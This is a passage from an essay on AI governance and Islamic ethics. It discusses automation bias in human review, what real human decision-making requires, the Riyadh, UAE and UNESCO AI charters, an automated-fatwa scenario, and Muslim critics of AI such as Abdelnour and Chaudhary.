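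Reliance on recommendations can also be hard to detect from results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes experiments in which people were cautious about saying yes when they worked without recommendations, but said yes more readily when they received them. Measures of performance did not capture the change. An official in the transport office might likewise start suspending drivers on weaker evidence and make no more mistakes than before, but more of those mistakes would be suspensions of safe drivers.

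The evidence from courts is more reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that risk scores have had at most a very modest effect on judges' decisions, and that in one study the effect shrank over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all American, but they are evidence against assuming that judges simply follow a COMPAS score. They also call into question how useful the scores are, since a tool that judges mostly ignore cannot do much good.

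### When a signature breaches the trust

The doctors in these trials judged their cases, though the machine's output sometimes misled them. An official who approves files without opening them, like the one at Suhaila's bank, has not judged. Only the official's conduct looks like a breach of amanah, because people entrusted her with judging and she kept the title without doing the work. The misled doctor's mistake may be serious and may require compensation, but it is a different kind of failure.

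Al-Mawardi allows a ruler to appoint two viziers who may act only on what they agree about. If one goes along with his colleague while still disagreeing, the joint act is invalid, because a vizier may not carry out what he does not judge to be correct. The nurses who accepted recommendations they distrusted would be in a similar position. Al-Mawardi was discussing a vizier who disagreed, so applying the rule to an official who has no opinion either way extends it. But his reason seems to cover her, since she has not judged the act to be correct either.

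Having an official sign decisions without considering them can be worse than openly leaving them to a program. If the city announces that a program suspends licences, Karim knows to demand a hearing. If the notice says that an official has reviewed his case, he may reasonably but wrongly assume that somebody considered his side, and give up. Much of the blame belongs to whoever gave the official two hundred files a morning. Under the shepherd hadith, her manager answers for her working conditions as well as for the drivers.

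So a government that adopts the decision claim has a duty to ensure that a person actually decides. If it cannot, it does less harm by admitting that the program decides and paying for proper appeals.

### What keeping authority requires

*From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in healthcare, reports recent arguments that a clinician, as well as being present, needs relevant knowledge, room to think, the authority to decide and a real chance to intervene. An official in the transport office would need much the same.

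The official's power to refuse depends partly on how much trouble refusing causes her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If the official can approve a suspension with one click but must fill in a form and telephone her supervisor to reject it, she will probably approve some that she doubts. Rejecting a suspension should take no longer than approving it, and a high rejection rate should not by itself count against her.

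To give an official enough time, the office could measure how long she takes to decide a file without the program and limit her daily caseload accordingly. But the office would then lose much of the speed it bought the program for. Even in the Spanish experiment, where the assistant improved diagnosis, consultations took 10.7% longer with it.

Knowledge means seeing the evidence as well as the score, and knowing where the program tends to fail. Expertise gives only partial protection against the program's errors. In an older mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The program's explanations are no substitute for this knowledge. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased system lowered diagnostic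 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

The official must also have reasons of her own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people record their judgment before they see the recommendation, and then explain why they agree or disagree with it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. With those entries for a few hundred suspensions, the office could count how often the official gave up a correct view after seeing the program's recommendation and how often she corrected a mistake. It could also add old cases with known errors to her queue, as long as no real driver's licence depended on them.

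Few offices could do all this for every decision, and the ruler al-Mawardi describes did not try to. Inspecting a sample and hearing every appeal may be enough for suspensions that the city can quickly reverse, but the court should meet every condition for every prison sentence.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual. Researchers could compare officials deciding alone, officials deciding with a program, and a program deciding alone with a quick appeal to an official. They would have to use real caseloads and count both the errors made and the errors people got corrected. If officials who review every case catch hardly any of the program's mistakes, the practical argument for the decision claim fails in that setting. If they catch many, the supporters of delegation have to explain why the city should give up that review.

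No trial can show whether God requires a person to judge Karim's case, but a fiqh council could rule on it for those who accept its authority. The council would need to be more specific than the Academy was in 2025 and say whether a program that exercises discretion is an invalid agent, because it lacks understanding, or a tool through which its user acts. If it is a tool, the council would also have to decide whether a person who fixes a rule in advance has "judged between people" in the sense of 4:58. A council that said yes would allow the transport director to automate suspensions under rules he had written and understood. It could still forbid him to use a program whose rules he could not state, because he would not know what he had judged.

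## Whether the Islamic concepts change what AI governance requires

Governments could write most of the safeguards discussed so far into law without using Islamic terms. One could therefore object that amanah and khilafah only rename accountability and stewardship, principles that secular codes already contain. If so, a Muslim regulator would require the same things of a bank or a court as a secular regulator would.

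One way to test the objection is to remove the Islamic idea and see whether anyone would then have to act differently. Canadian Muslim Journal's late-November editorial *Humility or Hubris* (2026) does poorly on this test. It argues that nobody can hand moral responsibility to a machine because each person answers for their own deeds, and it compares the race to build superintelligence with the pride of Iblis, the Qur'an's Satan. It then calls for global limits on superintelligence, independent safety audits, and a voice for people outside Silicon Valley, including faith communities. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio already wanted the global limits, for reasons that did not depend on Islamic ideas.

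But an editorial writer can back any policy they like. Official texts are a better test, because governments have to agree on their contents. The natural secular comparison is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021).

### The Riyadh and UAE charters

ICESCO and SDAIA say they wrote the Riyadh Charter to express Islamic values. ICESCO is an intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture in the Islamic world, and SDAIA is the Saudi data and AI authority. They launched the charter together in September 2024. ICESCO's 53 member states approved it unanimously the following March, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). At the Fiqh Academy's session in Doha in May 2025, ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, said that existing international charters had failed to take the values of the Islamic world into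 account (ICESCO, 2025).

ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a guide for education ministers, groups its principles by whether they apply to AI systems, people or institutions. Under its principles for people, developers and users should be wise, responsible, competent and reliable. Its principles for governance call for human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for people the systems harm to obtain redress and compensation.

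The guide does not explain what human control involves. A transport office might claim human control because an official approves every suspension, or merely because someone can switch the program off.

The guide's English text uses neither "amanah" nor "khilafah", though it calls Islam a moral compass for the digital age and says AI should respect the central role of the family. A reader might also connect "reliability" with amanah, which has a similar meaning as a trait of character. But none of the principles depends on a trust from God, and people can ask a developer to be reliable with or without religious belief.

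The charter's origins make this less surprising. Six of the seven documents that ICESCO names as models, including UNESCO's Recommendation, come from secular bodies. The Saudi newspaper Okaz presents the charter as one result of the kingdom's early support for that Recommendation. In its launch announcement, SDAIA hoped that people would use AI "in a manner consistent with globally shared human values". Fifty-three governments with different legal systems can also agree on "accountability" more easily than on a theology of trusteeship. The bland wording may therefore reflect diplomacy, so it is weak evidence that the Islamic concepts have nothing to add.

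The charter's most distinctive proposal is a principle of truth and authenticity, which ICESCO says goes beyond transparency and explainability. At the launch, ICESCO (2024) connected the charter with worries about human creativity and the originality of research. A student who openly hands in an essay written by a chatbot has been transparent but has not done original work, so the principle does require more than transparency. It doesn't need a religious basis, though, because a secular university would also object to the essay.

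The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* says human oversight is meant to correct errors and biases, which an official can do after a program has decided. This is a weaker requirement than the charter's phrase "irreplaceable value of human judgment" suggests, since taken literally the phrase seems to require a person to make the decision. The wording appeals to ethical values, social standards and the spirit of the UAE, and does not mention Islam.

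Neither charter describes a penalty. ICESCO (2025) announced an agreement with SDAIA in December 2025 to implement the Riyadh Charter through joint initiatives and training. At the Baku launch of a new index for the Islamic world, an SDAIA spokesman said the index would turn the charter's principles into indicators for evaluating countries' progress, Leaders MENA reported. A low score might embarrass a minister, but Suhaila, the caterer who lost her deposit, could not take it to court. The charter's promise of compensation would help her only if her own country wrote it into law. The UAE Government likewise refers companies to existing laws and treaties, so any punishment would have to come from those.

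### UNESCO's rules

Like the Riyadh Charter, UNESCO's secular Recommendation is voluntary and carries no penalties, but it is more exact about what people have to do. States should ensure that it is always possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity, which rules out holding the system itself liable. People may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but they keep ultimate responsibility. If a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, a human should make the final determination. Anyone whose rights a decision affects should be able to get the reasons and put their case to a member of staff who can correct the decision.

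UNESCO therefore distinguishes being accountable for a decision from making it, more clearly than either charter or many Muslim writers do. Under its rules, the transport director could automate the suspension of taxi licences as long as drivers like Karim could reach an official with the power to restore them, but a court could not let a COMPAS score determine a prison sentence. Al-Mawardi's rules for viziers pointed to much the same distinction, so the renaming objection is largely right for ordinary public decisions.

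Mona Hamdy, who teaches applied ethics at Harvard, accepts the overlap but denies that it makes the Islamic framework redundant. The purposes of Islamic law "align seamlessly with global technical standards", writes Hamdy, in *What Islam can contribute to the global AI ethics debate*, while giving those standards a deeper moral and spiritual foundation. (She praises the Riyadh Charter, and hopes the region will go on to create enforceable standards.)

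A rule's religious foundation might matter when the rule becomes inconvenient. Suppose a government decides that human review of prison sentences costs too much. A judge who believes God commanded her to judge fairly will not think a finance minister can release her from that command. But a judge who believes in human rights can resist for a similar reason, since UNESCO describes human dignity as inviolable and inherent. Both judges would also have to show that fairness requires human review, which the Qur'an's command to judge fairly does not establish. The religious foundation gives believers a powerful motive to keep the rule, and perhaps a better chance of persuading other believers, but it does not produce a different rule.

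### Unseen acts, refusal and character

Accountability after death gives the defenders a better case, because it covers acts that no regulator will ever discover. An engineer might know that her company's credit model is wrongly refusing people and keep quiet. Ten years later, the company has closed and it is too late for anyone to sue. UNESCO recommends audits and protection for whistle-blowers, but a company that no longer exists won't be audited. Muslims believe that God still knows what she did, and scholars commonly teach that repentance for wronging someone includes restoring what that person lost, if possible. She may still have a duty to find the people she harmed, or at least to tell someone what happened.

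Abdelnour says AI cannot experience repentance as a human being does. A developer can correct the model, but the model cannot seek forgiveness from the people it refused. On this point, the Islamic view adds something to what a person must do, but much less to what a government can require, because an inspector cannot check for repentance.

Some defenders think the Islamic framework also leaves more room to refuse a technology before anyone builds it. In *The Future and the Artificial*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhary (2024) says that a good future with AI would preserve the option for individuals and whole communities to say no without being put at a disadvantage.

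Secular AI ethics also leaves room for refusal. UNESCO offers its Recommendation as a basis for societies to "accept or reject AI technologies" and respects some people's desire not to take part in every technological development. It also expects anyone who adopts an AI method to justify it as appropriate and proportionate. ICESCO seems much keener on adoption, calling AI "a continuation" of Islamic culture's scientific traditions and urging the Islamic world to capitalise on it. On refusal, the secular text is closer to Chaudhary than the official Islamic one is.

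Chaudhary goes further than UNESCO by requiring that people not be disadvantaged for refusing an AI assessment. A bank could respect a customer's wish to avoid its credit model by sending her to a loan officer, but if she then waited six weeks and paid a higher fee, she would be worse off for refusing. To meet his condition, the bank would have to offer the human assessment on equal terms, and its other customers might have to share the cost. Such a rule would change what banks do, but a regulator could impose it without being Muslim.

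The Islamic concepts may also make the moral discipline of the people who build AI part of its governance. Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* warns less that AI will overthrow humanity than that it "will erode stewardship itself", as people hand decisions of conscience to systems. If this is right, a company needs procedures that record what employees did, but it also needs employees who keep using their consciences. UNESCO concentrates on audits, impact assessments and ethics training, whereas ICESCO asks for virtues by name. A company could act on that request by promoting an engineer who delayed a launch over a failed safety test, where another firm might have sidelined her.

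This difference between the two codes is real, but it does not separate Islamic from secular ethics. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has also argued, without relying on Islam, that technology needs wisdom, justice and humility. *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (Abdelnour, 2025) uses her work to support its argument.

### An automated fatwa

The disagreement with UNESCO is clearer when the decision is religious. In a hypothetical case, the ministry of religious affairs in a country with few muftis installs a program to answer personal religious questions. Maryam asks whether she owes zakat on the gold jewellery she wears. Hanafi jurists require zakat on such jewellery, while most jurists of the other schools exempt it. The program asks which school she follows and how much gold she has, then rules that she owes 2.5% of its value. It labels the answer as AI-generated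 and gives its reasons. The ministry accepts legal responsibility, and a mufti will review any answer on request.

The ministry appears to meet UNESCO's standards. It has chosen to cede control in a limited context where nobody's life is at stake, and a legal entity is responsible. Maryam can ask for a review before she pays, and a person can correct a mistake.

AbuTaleb and colleagues would still forbid it, because the program applied a general rule to one person's circumstances. They would let the program explain how the schools differ, but a mufti would have to answer Maryam. If one questioner in fifty asks for a review, the muftis read one answer in fifty under UNESCO's rules and all fifty under AbuTaleb and colleagues' rules. The other forty-nine people then wait longer for an answer but get a scholar's judgment.

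The Islamic concept affects the result here, because requiring a fatwa to have an accountable author would keep the ban in place even if the program became as accurate as a good mufti. The ministry could comply with both frameworks by following the stricter one, since UNESCO doesn't require anyone to automate fatwas.

Muslim scholars do not all agree on the stricter rule, either. Abdelnour believes that AI can neither issue fatwas nor lead prayers, since leading prayer requires intention, awareness of God and humble reverence. But he also describes Shoaib Malik's work on a possible "iMufti". Malik thinks such systems could enrich Islamic law if people managed them critically. A ministry that found Malik more persuasive might leave Maryam's answer as it was.

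Outside religious rulings, the greatest differences come from particular prohibitions. A company could build a fair, transparent program that sets interest rates or chooses wines for subscribers, and UNESCO's principles would give no obvious reason to stop it. A Muslim engineer who considers interest and wine forbidden would have to refuse at the design stage, and the Fiqh Academy's condition that AI serve a lawful purpose would support that refusal. But the refusal follows from the rules on interest and wine and doesn't depend on khilafah.

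### The opposite criticism

Some critics think the Islamic argument adds too little to secular governance. Others object that asking who will answer for an AI system seems to take for granted that the system will exist. Chaudhary makes this complaint about the question of what a good future with AI would look like. People who accept that question, he writes, appear to have nothing left to do but "negotiate the terms of the surrender".

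Chaudhary compares AI engineers to the sorcerers who served Pharaoh in the Qur'an's story of Moses. The sorcerers made ropes and staffs seem alive, and the trick depended on hiding how they did it. In his view, AI companies make software seem to have a mind while hiding the vast computing infrastructure and the workers around the world who supply essential input. This exposes a gap in the earlier discussion of Suhaila's deposit, which ignored anyone who had labelled the vendor's data. But the hadith of the shepherd makes an employer answerable for such workers, so this part of his criticism extends the accountability argument more than it undermines it.

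Abdelnour worries instead that Muslims discussing AI dwell on the mind, asking whether a machine can reason, interpret scripture or issue a fatwa. He argues that this focus favours machines because it ties human worth to abilities that AI is acquiring. He points out that the Qur'an attributes understanding to the heart (*qalb*), which Islamic theology treats as a centre of thought and conscience as well as emotion. Qur'an 7:179, for example, describes people who "have hearts with which they do not understand". He infers that AI cannot truly understand anything, however well it imitates reasoning, because it has no such heart.

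Abdelnour thinks people should ask what AI is doing to them as well as what it can do for them. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening and gradually stops phoning his brother. The company protects his data, and a named executive would answer for any fault. Although an auditor might find nothing wrong, Abdelnour would, because he accepts AI that assists a companion, teacher or imam but not AI that replaces one. He also cites al-Shatibi, who held that Islamic law aims to free people from the rule of their desires. A system that learns what its users crave and supplies more of it works against that aim, even if they are satisfied.

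This is a good argument against treating a responsible executive as sufficient. It is less effective against amanah, because the widower also has trusts to keep, including his duties to his family. Abdelnour does not reject the Islamic accountability concepts. He draws on khilafah, maslaha and sadd al-dhara'i', and sums up his attitude to AI as "yes, but".

Abdelnour's remedy starts with the individual, following Qur'an 13:11, where God does not change people's condition until they change what is in themselves. He calls regulation necessary but not sufficient. It is especially necessary when the person affected has no choice. Suhaila could not have stopped the bank's model from misreading her income by examining her own intentions. Abdelnour leaves the question of how to reform the heart to further research, so a government would struggle to base a policy on his remedy.

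*Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), in the Indian news magazine *The Week*, goes further and draws on Seyyed Hossein Nasr and the Malaysian philosopher Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas to object that AI disrupts the order of creation. In this account, God made creation an ordered whole (*nizam*) in balance (*mizan*), in which each being has a rank in relation to him. AI turns things into data and so cuts them off from the relations that give them their place. Because AI has no intention or obligations before God, it does not count as an intellect, and people who defer to it as an authority invert the hierarchy of knowledge.

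Turning life into data does not seem wrong in itself, because Islamic law does it too. It sets a wealth threshold for zakat and each heir's fraction of an estate. Abdelnour notes that al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose name gave us the word "algorithm", worked partly to serve the Qur'an's law of inheritance. If turning life into data were wrong in itself, the bank would have wronged Suhaila by reducing her work to monthly figures, even if the model had approved her, and audits and compensation would not address that wrong.

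The cosmological criticism is more convincing about authority. Jurists use arithmetic to divide an estate, but not to decide who counts as an heir. The Week warns especially about the religious sciences, where chains of interpretation could be reduced to pattern matching. Its practical advice would then be close to that of AbuTaleb and colleagues, who also want scholars to keep authority over rulings. For a court or a bank, the criticism offers a reason for suspicion, but no way to tell a harmful use of numbers from an ordinary one.

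### How widely Muslims hold these views

The charters and essays are poor evidence of what most Muslims think. Fifty-three governments approved the Riyadh Charter, but their vote doesn't show what engineers or worshippers think, and the Canadian editorial represents only one journal. Surveys and interviews would be better evidence if researchers asked separately who should make a decision and who should answer for it. A scholar on an Islamic bank's Shari'a committee might insist that people answer for every loan but be happy for a program to approve the loans. A questionnaire that asked only whether "humans should remain responsible" would miss that view.

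Researchers could also test the claim about inner discipline by asking developers whether they expect to answer to God for their work, then comparing how often the two groups report faults that nobody else has noticed. The comparison would have to account for differences between employers, since a devout engineer whose company punishes people for reporting faults may report fewer than an atheist whose company encourages it.
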